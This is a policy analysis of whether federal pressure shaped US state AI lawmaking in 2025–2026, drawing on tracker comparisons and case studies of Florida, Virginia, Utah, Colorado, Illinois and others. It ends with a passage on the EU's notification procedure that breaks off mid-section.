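In 2025, states passed 38 of their 159 AI laws after July 1, and seven states passed their first AI law of the year in those months. If the same share of 2026's laws comes after July 1, the year will end with about 143, a tenth fewer than in 2025 and a third more than in 2024. California's first AI laws of 2026 also came after July 1. By mid-September its governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

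Of the states with no new AI law by July 1, four had no session, ten were still in session, and seven had finished their sessions. If federal pressure kept any state from passing any AI law in the first half of 2026, it must have done so in those seven.

Even those seven may have had nothing urgent left to pass. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* found that 67 of the 144 AI laws it counted for 2025 dealt with deepfakes. A state that made sexual deepfakes a crime in 2025 had no need to do it again in 2026. This would reduce the number of states passing AI laws more than the number of laws, because it mostly affects states that pass one or two simple AI laws and then stop. Consistent with this, states with any new AI law averaged 3.1 new laws by mid-2025 and 3.8 by mid-2026.

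Deference among less active states would produce the same averages. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to read what the seven legislatures did with their other AI bills. A state that already had a deepfake law and saw no other proposals had met its needs. Suppression becomes a serious possibility if a committee approved a bill on AI developers and the leadership then shelved it.

### Party control and broadband money

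Republican states that held a session were about as likely as Democratic states to pass an AI law, although they should have been less likely if the White House discouraged state laws mainly through party loyalty. By July 1, 14 of the 20 states under full Republican control that held a session had passed one (70%), compared with 11 of the 16 under full Democratic control (69%). The Republican share falls to 61% if it includes Texas, Montana and North Dakota, which held no session.

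The other four states with new AI laws were among the 11 with divided governments, a group that includes Nevada. A much smaller share of these states passed AI laws than of states under either party's full control. Divided governments often struggle to agree on bills, so expected federal regulation isn't needed to explain the difference.

This check is limited because California's laws raise the Democratic share to 75% and other Democratic states were still in session. Data from a single date also can't show whether Republican states did less than they would have otherwise. Answering that would require the center to publish how many states of each party had passed AI laws by the same date in 2025.

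Brennen also compared states' shares of the BEAD broadband money. The first two rows of the table use Brennen's averages, and the third leaves out the four states that had no session.

| Group compared | Average for states with a 2026 AI law | Average for states without one |
|---|---|---|
| All states, July 1 | $742.2 million | $920.9 million |
| After California is added to the states with a law | $779.6 million | $873.7 million |
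| As above, without the four states that had no session | $779.6 million | About $812 million |

Moving California from one group to the other cuts the gap roughly in half, from $179 million to $94 million, but does not change its direction. Brennen gives the two averages in the second row the other way round, with $873.7 million for states that have AI laws, which would mean that the move reverses the comparison. But moving one state cannot change the total for all 50, which is about $40.9 billion on the July 1 figures. The order in the table gives that total, while Brennen's order would add almost $1 billion.

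Texas accounts for most of the remaining gap. It received about $3.3 billion, more than any other state, and counts as a state without a 2026 AI law only because its legislature did not meet that year. Excluding all four states whose legislatures did not meet reduces the gap to about $32 million, or 4%.

Even a large gap would have been hard to interpret, because a state's total award is a poor measure of how much it depends on the money. West Virginia's $1.2 billion is nearly $700 per resident, while California's $1.9 billion is less than $50. The executive order also threatened only the non-deployment funds, which vary by state. The corrected figures support Brennen's finding of no simple pattern by party or BEAD money, but they can't rule out an effect on a few heavily exposed states.

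### What the laws covered

The subjects of state AI laws changed more than their number. Companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner, became the most active area of lawmaking. In 2025 Brennen counted companion chatbot laws in two states, California and New York. In the first half of 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills and enacted 14 of them, in six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Most of these laws require safeguards against self-harm and sexual content involving minors, and a warning that the chatbot is not human. Republican-backed bills were more likely to add strong age checks and parental oversight.

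States also expanded consumer protection. They passed at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington. Several states, including Nebraska and Connecticut, limited or regulated the use of AI to vary prices.

The number of data centre laws, which the center counts separately from AI laws, hardly changed, from 27 by mid-2025 to 28 by mid-2026, but their content changed a great deal. For about 15 years, states had mostly offered data centres tax breaks. In 2026, Oklahoma required utilities to design rates that make large users cover the costs they create, and Idaho limited where data centres could buy water for cooling.

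Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which require companies to check whether their AI treats some groups unfairly, nearly disappeared. Colorado scaled back its AI Act, and no other state passed a similar law.

Laws on frontier models advanced slowly. Illinois followed California and New York in passing one, and added a requirement for independent audits (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Connecticut adopted only protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. The Trump administration opposed frontier model laws more consistently than other AI laws, and Democrats had full control of all four state governments.

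### Exemptions or public demand?

Pluribus News concluded that President Trump's efforts had probably changed the types of AI bills that states passed but had done little to limit their number. This conclusion rests largely on the executive order's exemptions for child safety and data centres, two subjects on which states were then especially active. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have reduced the order's chilling effect, but he also expects that both subjects would have attracted attention without the order.

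The timing favours public demand as the explanation. Brennen and colleagues finished their review of 2025 before Trump signed the order, and they already described a shift from algorithmic discrimination towards transparency, consumer protection and companion chatbots. All of the dozens of comprehensive discrimination bills introduced in 2025 had failed. An exemption announced in December 2025 can't have caused a shift that was already under way.

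Republican interest in chatbots also came before the exemption. MultiState's list for 2025 includes a Utah law on mental health chatbots and a New Hampshire law that punishes operators who knowingly direct a chatbot to encourage children to harm themselves. The Transparency Coalition, which follows state AI laws, connects the chatbot laws of 2025 to reports of teenagers' suicides. On data centres, dozens of cities have paused construction, which points to local opposition more than to anything in a federal order. Laws on insurers grew as well, although the order did not list consumer protection among its exemptions. (The White House later said it would leave such laws alone.)

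Public demand seems to better explain why states chose these subjects, but the exemptions may have helped some bills pass by making them easier for Republicans to support. Eight Republican states enacted chatbot laws in six months, and their legislators could do so without openly defying the president.

Brennen and colleagues attribute the collapse of the discrimination bills partly to the administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. If they are right, that part of the collapse would reflect party loyalty rather than deference to Congress. They also report that the push for a moratorium in 2025 appears to have had the opposite effect, spurring several Democratic states to pass strong AI laws.

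### Why the trackers disagree

Published totals for 2025 range from 20 AI laws to 159. The lowest is from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, which covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The Transparency Coalition counted 73 laws in 27 states. MultiState counted 144, using a broad definition that includes study committees, school programmes, self-driving cars and facial recognition.

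The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, runs the largest database. Niparko cites its 2026 totals of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted. But researchers at the University of California, Davis, examined an earlier version with about 1,500 bills and found that nearly 400 had nothing to do with AI. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* reports that 1,116 relevant bills remained for 2020 to 2025, of which 175 had become law. New York University counted more than that in 2024 and 2025 alone.

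| Tracker | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL | Bills in a very broad AI database | – | Over 1,000 introduced; over 100 enacted by mid-year | 1,539 introduced; 280 enacted |
| MultiState | AI policy, including study groups and self-driving cars | About 635 introduced; 99 enacted | 1,208 introduced; 144 enacted | – |
| New York University | AI laws, with data centres counted separately | 107 enacted in 41 states | 159 enacted in 46 states | 109 enacted in 29 states by July 1 |
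| UC Davis | NCSL's bills after removal of unrelated ones | – | 1,116 introduced and 175 enacted in 2020–2025 combined | – |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills affecting private companies' AI | – | 210 introduced; 20 passed | – |

Trackers also count bills and laws differently. New York often has two matching bills for one law, and MultiState counts these as two introductions and one enactment. MultiState assigns laws to legislative sessions, so its 2025 list includes two Virginia laws signed in 2024. Twenty-three states let unfinished bills carry over from 2025 to 2026, while 21 require legislators to reintroduce them, so a revived bill may or may not count as new.

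Comparing counts from different trackers or periods can therefore produce misleading trends in either direction. NCSL's figure of more than 100 laws in 38 states, which Built In cites, covers only the first half of 2025. Comparing it with 280 for 2026 would suggest a huge rise. Comparing New York University's 159 for all of 2025 with its 109 for half of 2026 would suggest a steep fall.

### Bills, laws and duties on developers

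States clearly introduced more AI bills in 2026. NCSL's total grew by roughly half, and Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that nearly every state with a session introduced AI bills. Jones was writing for a technology trade association that wants a single national approach and therefore has a reason to emphasize how active the states are, but the other trackers agree.

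States introduced more AI bills in 2026 but passed roughly the same number of laws, so a smaller share of bills probably passed. Deference to expected federal regulation could explain this if it discourages passing bills more than introducing them. But the share had already fallen from 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, according to MultiState, and a surge in similar bills would lower it without any federal influence.

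Few state AI laws impose duties on the companies that build AI. MultiState sorted the first 136 laws of 2025 and found that 26 bound private developers or deployers (businesses that use AI in their work), and only ten of those placed duties on developers. If a federal threat had prevented half of those ten, the national total would have fallen by five laws, or less than 4%, a drop too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between years.

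States do not seem to have passed fewer AI laws that bind companies in 2026. By July 1, they had passed about 20 on chatbots and insurance alone, compared with the 28 that MultiState counted for all of 2025. Any suppression was more likely limited to laws imposing broad duties on developers, such as testing models or reporting incidents.

### A study that could isolate the effect

A good test would follow individual bills. Readers who did not know what had happened to each bill would first judge whether the federal proposal pending at the time would have displaced it. The researcher could then compare the AI bills judged likely to be displaced with bills on other technology, such as social media or privacy, in the same legislature, because the number of AI laws may rise and fall with the number of technology laws in general. In 2025, the number of all state technology laws increased by 45%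 and the number of AI laws by 49%, according to Brennen and colleagues.

A second comparison is between legislatures that had already adjourned when a House committee approved the moratorium on May 13, 2025, and those still in session. Most legislatures had set their calendars long before, so the timing of the federal proposal was close to random relative to their sessions. Legislatures that sit later in the year tend to be more professional, so the researcher should measure how each group changed from its own earlier years.

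Suppose that in late-sitting legislatures the pass rate for AI bills falls by 3 percentage points while the rate for other technology bills rises by 1, so AI bills lose 4 points relative to other technology bills. Suppose also that in legislatures that finished early, AI bills lose 1 point relative to other technology bills. The estimated effect of the federal proposal is the difference between these two losses, a 3-point reduction in the pass rate for AI bills.

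The researcher could use AI bills on child safety to separate expected displacement from fear of a penalty. The 2025 moratorium threatened many of these bills, but the White House promised to spare them in 2026. If legislators expected displacement, these bills should have slowed in May and June 2025 and recovered afterwards. If legislators feared penalties, bills on developers should have slowed in the spring of 2026, especially in states with a lot of non-deployment money per resident.

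The main obstacle is the small number of relevant bills. Even a simple comparison of two groups needs about 350 bills in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the passage rate from 12% to 6%. The Future of Privacy Forum found only 210 bills affecting private companies in 2025. Researchers would learn more from committee votes and amendments, which are more common than new laws and would also show which bills legislators narrowed before passing.

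## Why particular states dropped, narrowed or passed AI bills

In April 2026, the speaker of Florida's House blocked an AI bill and said Congress would soon deal with the subject. No other state leader whose AI bill stalled that year cited an expected federal law so directly. Virginia legislators were more worried about losing broadband money, and Republicans in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska faced direct opposition from the White House. Colorado narrowed its AI law, but its governor had wanted changes since 2024, a year before the House of Representatives passed its moratorium.

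### Florida

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, asked the 2026 legislature to pass an "AI Bill of Rights". The bill, SB 482, would have restricted children's use of companion chatbots and required chatbots to tell people they were not talking to a human. The Senate passed it 35–2, but House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, declined to take it up. A similar House bill sat in committee for almost two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026).

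DeSantis then added AI to the agenda of a special session on the state's congressional districts. On April 28, the Senate approved a new version 37–1, and Perez refused again. WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026) reported that Perez gave as his reasons that President Trump's executive order had made AI a federal matter and that he expected Congress to address it "soon". Sam Garrison, who was due to succeed Perez as speaker, also hoped and expected that the federal government would pass something.

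A legislator who held back because they expected a federal law would give these reasons. Perez talked about who should regulate AI, not about what Florida might lose. But he was relying on the president's wishes as well as on a forecast that Congress would act, and in April that forecast was weak because Congress had no AI bill with broad support. The White House had also said it would leave state child-protection laws alone, so a federal law might have left much of Florida's bill intact. Party loyalty could explain his decision about as well as the expectation of a federal law.

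A personal feud could also explain why Florida House Speaker Perez rejected the AI bill. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) reports that Perez and Governor DeSantis had been at odds since Perez took over the House. On the same day, Perez also rejected a bill DeSantis wanted on exemptions from school vaccine requirements, which had nothing to do with federal AI policy. A speaker who simply wanted to defeat the governor would have rejected both bills.

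The feud is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perez said he opposed the vaccine bill because he was uncomfortable with unvaccinated children attending school. During the regular session, the legislature also passed a measure requiring companies that build very large data centres to pay for their own electricity and water. The White House had said that its federal bill would leave most rules on data centres to the states, so the House's choices roughly matched the president's division between federal and state matters.

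DeSantis leaves office in January and Perez will no longer be speaker, so their feud can't be the reason if the House still refuses to consider a chatbot bill in the 2027 session. If the House passes one while Congress remains inactive, its earlier refusal will be harder to explain. The House may have sincerely waited for Congress and then stopped waiting, or the feud may have blocked the bill until it ended.

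### Virginia and Missouri

Most of Virginia's AI bills failed in 2026. Democrats control the state's legislature and governorship, so loyalty to a Republican president can't explain the failures. Many of the bills had to pass through a House technology committee chaired by Cliff Hayes, a Democrat. According to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026), Hayes required that a bill not conflict with the state's consumer data law, impose a large cost on the state budget or put Virginia's BEAD broadband money at risk.

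The committee postponed several bills until 2027. HB 635, by the Democrat Michelle Lopes Maldonado, would have restricted companion chatbots that encourage self-harm. SB 796, by the Republican Tara Durant, was similar but covered only minors. SB 586, by the Democrat Saddam Salim, would have required health insurers to disclose how they use AI to manage claims. Cardinal News (2026) reported that Maldonado blamed the "chilling effect" of the executive order.

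Legislators gave different figures for the money at risk. In Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026), Hayes said $1.48 billion was at stake, roughly Virginia's entire BEAD award. But the executive order threatened only the non-deployment funds, which Cardinal News estimated at more than $800 million. Hayes used that smaller figure at a committee hearing on February 23. The committee had to guess which bills would endanger the money, because the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous state laws.

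Maldonado, a Virginia Democrat, at first thought the chatbot bill was safe because it protected children. But the order's exemption for child safety did not apply to its grant conditions. Maldonado took the threat to the grant money more seriously after the White House opposed a Utah bill that also dealt with child safety, putting pressure on Republicans there.

Hayes had other reasons to delay. He told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, and he told Radio IQ that waiting would let Virginia see how other states regulated AI. Waiting for that second reason is a form of free-riding. But Hayes also said that states needed to deal with AI's harms because the federal government had no plan, which suggests that he wasn't holding back because he expected Congress to act soon.

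Salim changed his mind about how serious the threat was. In February, just after the committee postponed the insurance bill, he said the concerns were "real". He later called the executive order a "smoke screen" for slow legislators and doubted the bill would have cost Virginia any money. If it had, he said, the state could have sued. Some legislators may have used the threat to justify a delay they wanted anyway. But Hayes also applied his tests to his own bills, including one on certifying trusted AI providers, which he turned into a study.

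The threat also weakened a bill that passed. Sam Rasoul, a Democratic delegate, wanted it to set requirements for how schools use AI, but the final version only asks the state education department to collect data and write guidance. Rasoul said the aim was "not to encroach on the EO". Legislators voted unanimously for an AI safety advisory board and for state programmes against AI fraud. These measures were unlikely to provoke the administration because they placed duties on the state rather than on AI companies.

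Fear of losing the broadband money best explains Virginia's delays. Legislators from both chambers cited it, and the governor's office said it was working with sponsors to take account of federal actions that put the money at risk.

Missouri offers weaker evidence of the same fear. MultiState reports that the state's AI liability bill met resistance over the possible loss of $900 million, but not that this concern decided the bill's fate. Republicans also control Missouri's government, so party loyalty would have pushed legislators against the bill too.

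### Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska

Utah's HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected employees who reported safety concerns. On February 12, 2026, the White House sent the Republican leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo saying that officials were "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (*Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026).

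A source told Axios that White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks (*White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*). The source said the officials urged Fiefia to abandon the bill and suggested no changes that would make it acceptable.

Days after the memo, House majority leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside without a vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reported that the House speaker understood the administration's concerns and promised further study. Utah's regular session lasts only about six weeks and ended on March 6, so opponents only had to delay the bill for three weeks after the memo to stop it for the year.

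The memo contained no legal argument, no mention of a coming federal law and no threat to withhold money. Republican leaders probably set the bill aside because a Republican White House asked them to, although they also knew about the threat to broadband grants. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he supported a federal standard but had a duty to protect his constituents in the meantime, and that he expected the debate to return in 2027.

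The administration does not seem to have stopped all AI lawmaking in Utah. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, lists Utah among the states that required developers to embed data showing when AI has made or altered an image or video. (Bloomberg Government had reported in March that none of the state's bills to regulate AI had passed.)

Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, introduced SB 2171 to regulate both frontier developers and companion chatbots, and promoted it at a hearing on March 24. Two weeks later, he supported an amendment that removed the rules for frontier developers. He told the committee that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, according to Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules*.

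Although Yager could have been making an excuse, his account is stronger evidence than a general remark about waiting for Washington. He described a call on a specific day, and the amendment removed the kind of rule that the White House had opposed in Utah.

Nebraska's LB 1083 changed in the same way. Tanya Storer, a Republican state senator, had proposed transparency and risk-management duties for AI companies, but the amended bill covered only chatbots. The evidence that the White House caused the change is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources and Storer did not comment. The administration described its contacts with both states as part of wider discussions of the president's priorities. Nebraska later passed a chatbot law.

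Pressure within the Republican Party explains these amendments better than an expected federal law does in Tennessee, and probably in Nebraska. Yager attributed his amendment to a request from the White House, not to anything Congress was likely to do. An expected federal law might still have made the amendments easier to accept. The White House had published its legislative framework on March 20, less than three weeks before Yager amended his bill.

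On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to President Trump, asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states. In the letter, quoted in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, they argued that state rules on transparency and child safety fell within the executive order's exemptions. They also accused federal officials of trying to "freeze state policymaking" and of undermining states' rights, a principle that conservatives had long defended.

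The signatories were a little over 1% of the country's roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators, and signing a letter is easier than passing a bill that the White House opposes. The letter also did not end the lobbying, since Yager received his phone call five weeks later.

### Colorado

Colorado's retreat from its 2024 AI Act began before the federal campaign against state AI laws. On May 7, 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, to veto the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it and that it could harm useful applications of AI. Polis signed it ten days later "with reservations", as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported.

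In a letter to legislators, Polis worried that the Act would create complicated duties for AI companies, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. He also called for federal rules that would preempt the states' differing requirements, according to Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*. By June 2024, state leaders were promising to narrow the Act's definition of AI because local businesses feared the expense of complying.

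In 2025 Polis supported the proposed federal moratorium, according to the Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. The moratorium would have stopped Colorado from enforcing the Act he had signed. Polis wanted Congress to displace state law, but his support doesn't show that he expected this to happen, and he had signed the Act without waiting for a federal law.

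Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they postponed the Act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, which gave them more time for a negotiation that had begun in 2024. The Senate had rejected the moratorium in July, and Trump did not sign the executive order until December, so an expected federal law is a poor explanation for the postponement.

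Federal pressure on Colorado became much stronger in April 2026. On April 9, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Act, and on April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case. It argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, and by exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity. This argument did not depend on Congress passing an AI law.

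The administration went to court against a state AI law in April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) announced its intervention in a company's lawsuit on April 24, and the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of April 27 lists the United States as a "Plaintiff-Intervenor". Levy reported on June 14 that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law. The discrepancy may arise because the department joined an existing lawsuit instead of starting its own. Levy also reported no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state over an AI law.

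The court halted enforcement on April 27 without deciding whether the Act was constitutional. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for the halt. They explained in their motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), that legislators were still trying to amend the Act. Weiser did not plan to write the rules for applying it until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until those rules were complete.

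Under the order, Weiser may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules. The same terms apply to any replacement the legislature passed during the 2026 session.

The legislature passed that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 9. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), the legislature had been trying to amend the original law for two years, over three sessions. The new law drops the original's focus on algorithmic discrimination and its broad requirements for companies to manage and assess risks. Instead, companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review. Polis signed it on May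 14, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The main cause of the narrowing was opposition from the governor and industry. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* likewise attributes the replacement to several years of bargaining between supporters of stronger AI regulation and people worried about the burden on companies. The Justice Department intervened only 15 days before the vote, so it can't have started the negotiation, which was almost two years old. Its intervention may have helped legislators who wanted a narrower law or made the others more willing to settle.

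Colorado still faced federal pressure after it narrowed its AI law. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement suggests that federal law may preempt even the new law. The xAI case could also delay the new law.

In August, the Justice Department took a position in a second case, over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make people in photographs appear naked. Website and app owners who let users create such images face penalties of up to $500,000. xAI had sued in July, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department did not say whether the court should block the ban, but argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry.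 Rules against sexual deepfakes are among the most common state AI laws, so states could no longer assume that a law on a popular subject would avoid a court challenge.

### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier developers even though the administration opposed such laws more than most other AI laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, soon after Congress rejected the moratorium and before Congress revived it. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while the Senate was still considering the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after Trump issued the executive order. If New York's leaders had been inclined to leave the issue to the federal government, these were two of the times they would have been most likely to drop the bill.

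New York weakened the RAISE Act before it became law. Negotiators removed the legislature's requirement for independent audits after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Companies had reason to oppose the audits whatever Congress did, so industry lobbying is enough to explain the change.

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires audits of AI developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits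 begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The bill's supporters treated the lack of a federal law as a reason to act. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes a speech by Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, in which she said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act." Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but had been unwilling to. Both are Democrats who gain from criticizing a Republican federal government, but Edly-Allen did sponsor the bill and Pritzker signed it.

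Illinois also copied much of its law from the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "core regulatory template" shared by all three, with similar definitions and thresholds. The overlap weakens the objection that state laws create a patchwork, because a company can meet most of the three states' requirements with one set of procedures. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice.

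Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, although developers had argued for a federal framework. An OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee in April that matching laws in the three states could help create a national direction. TechNet, an association of technology executives, still objected to the audits because there were no national standards for auditors to apply.

By the time Pritzker signed the bill, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft that would have overridden much of it. But the legislature had already put time and political capital into the bill, and a veto would not have recovered either. In the model of acting or waiting, this lowers the remaining one-time cost, c, which gives the state less reason to wait. A federal proposal should therefore discourage new bills more than it prompts vetoes of bills that have already passed.

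### Connecticut

Connecticut's law, SB 5, also survived the federal campaign, but legislators had scaled back their plans because of opposition from Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat. In both 2024 and 2025, the state Senate passed a broad AI bill by Senator James Maroney, also a Democrat. Each time, Lamont threatened a veto and the House speaker declined to hold a vote, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* The moratorium that Congress was considering in 2025 may not explain that year's failure, since the 2024 bill had failed in the same way before anyone had proposed a moratorium.

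For 2026, Maroney wrote a bill with Lamont and the attorney general. It passed the House 131–17 and the Senate 32–4, and Lamont signed it on May 29. Employers will have to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions, but Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that the law does not require risk assessments or mention "algorithmic discrimination". The law also contains protections for children who use companion chatbots.

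Leaving out algorithmic discrimination may have made Connecticut's law a less likely target for the Justice Department, which had attacked Colorado's Act on that subject a week before Connecticut's final vote. Still, Governor Lamont's veto threats are enough to explain the narrower approach, even without federal pressure.

### What separates the two groups

The table gives the best-supported explanation for each state's decision. It groups the Tennessee and Nebraska bills because legislators narrowed both to cover only chatbots.

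| State | Party in control | Main subject | Result | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Republican | Chatbots and consumer protection | Dropped in 2026 | Expected federal law, party loyalty or the feud with the governor |
| Virginia | Democratic | Chatbots and health insurers | Postponed to 2027 | Fear of losing BEAD money |
| Missouri | Republican | Liability for AI harms | Met resistance | Fear of losing BEAD money, or party loyalty |
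| Utah | Republican | Frontier developers | Set aside | White House pressure within the party |
| Tennessee and Nebraska | Republican | Frontier developers and chatbots | Narrowed | White House pressure within the party |
| Colorado | Democratic | Important decisions about people | Postponed, then narrowed | Objections from the governor and industry |
| Connecticut | Democratic | Employment and chatbots | Passed | Agreement with the governor on a narrower bill |
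| California, New York and Illinois | Democratic | Frontier developers | Passed | Wish to regulate without waiting for Congress |

Party control is a good explanation for which states imposed broad duties on frontier developers. All three states that did so have Democratic governments, while comparable bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska stalled or were narrowed. Party control does not explain the outcome in Virginia, though. Republican states have also passed other kinds of AI law. Texas enacted its AI law in 2025, and Indiana barred health providers from relying only on automated systems to process claims.

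Republican legislators do not seem to object to frontier safety rules as such. Republicans sponsored the bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, and most Republicans in Illinois voted for that state's law. But the Illinois Republicans were in the minority and could not have stopped the bill, so their votes show little about how they would have responded to a call from the White House if those votes had decided the outcome.

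The outcome depended largely on a few people with the power to block a bill. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that legislators often support AI rules but that whoever occupies a "choke point" gets intimidated. Florida's Senate passed its bill twice by large margins before the House speaker stopped it. In Utah the House majority leader stopped a bill, and in Virginia a single committee held up bills that the state Senate had passed. The voting records support Carson's point about who decided, but his group favours AI regulation, and those who blocked the bills may have had motives other than intimidation. The number of legislators who favour a bill can therefore be a poor predictor of whether a federal threat will stop it.

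A bill's subject affected the administration's response more than it affected whether a state held back. The White House opposed rules for frontier developers in three Republican states and accepted chatbot rules in two of them. Yet Florida and Virginia both shelved chatbot bills, so a bill on an apparently safe subject could still be shelved when a legislative leader wanted to wait or feared the state would lose grants.

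The cases are weaker evidence about legislative capacity. California, New York and Illinois have well-resourced legislatures, which fits the smoking study's findings, but they are also Democratic and less dependent on broadband grants. Utah's short session clearly helped opponents, but a longer one might not have saved a bill that the White House considered unfixable.

Federal broadband (BEAD) funding helps explain why Democratic states differed from one another. Virginia's award is about $170 per resident. In the Commerce Department's 2023 allocations, Illinois received about $1.04 billion, or $80 per resident, and Connecticut $144 million, or $40 per resident. California's award is less than $50 per resident. These differences are large, although only part of each award was under threat.

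Connecticut and Virginia make the most useful comparison. Democrats control both governments, both legislatures are part-time, and both considered rules for companion chatbots in early 2026. Connecticut had about a tenth as much broadband money to lose and passed its bill, as one would expect if the grant threat had suppressed Virginia's bills. But Connecticut's governor had helped write the bill, and its legislature voted in May, more than two months after Virginia's committee postponed its bills. By then the Commerce Department's missed deadline had made the threat less credible.

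## European Union: when pending rules stop national laws

A European government that wants to regulate online AI services may have to delay its draft for a year because a similar EU law is pending. American states have no such duty while a bill is before Congress. The EU duty protects the single market, in which companies can sell goods and services across all 27 member states. The duty covers only some kinds of rules and expires, and the longest waits apply only if the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asks for them.

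### Shared power to make law

The EU and its member states share the power to regulate the single market, an arrangement called shared competence. Article 2(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states legislate "to the extent that the Union has not exercised its competence". Proposing a law does not exercise that competence, so under this article alone, France could regulate AI while an EU law was pending as freely as California can while Congress debates a federal one. Once the EU has legislated, member states lose the power to legislate only on the matters that the EU law governs, under a protocol to the treaties.

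The preamble to the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, rules out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows them. The Act allows stricter national rules on only a few subjects. Member states may give workers more protection when employers use AI, and they may pass stricter rules on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

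### The notification procedure

The duty to wait comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015). A member state must send the Commission any draft "technical regulation" while it can still make substantial changes to the text. The term covers product requirements, such as testing and labelling, and rules aimed specifically at services that companies normally provide for payment, at a distance, electronically and at a user's request.

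A rule requiring chatbot providers to report incidents would need notification, but a rule requiring every company to report dangerous accidents probably would not, because it would affect online services only incidentally. Extending an American state's 72-hour rule to every company could protect it from a federal override, and the same change could therefore keep a European version out of the notification procedure.

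The government may not adopt a notified draft for three months from the day the Commission receives it. During this standstill, the Commission and the other member states can send comments, which the government must take into account as far as possible. Comments do not extend the standstill.

A detailed opinion is a formal warning from the Commission or another member state that the draft may create obstacles to trade within the EU. It extends the standstill to a total of six months for products and four for services. The government must also explain how it intends to respond, according to the European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief*. The government can still adopt the draft when the period ends, but the Commission may then take the government to court.

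Two longer blocks protect EU laws that do not exist yet:

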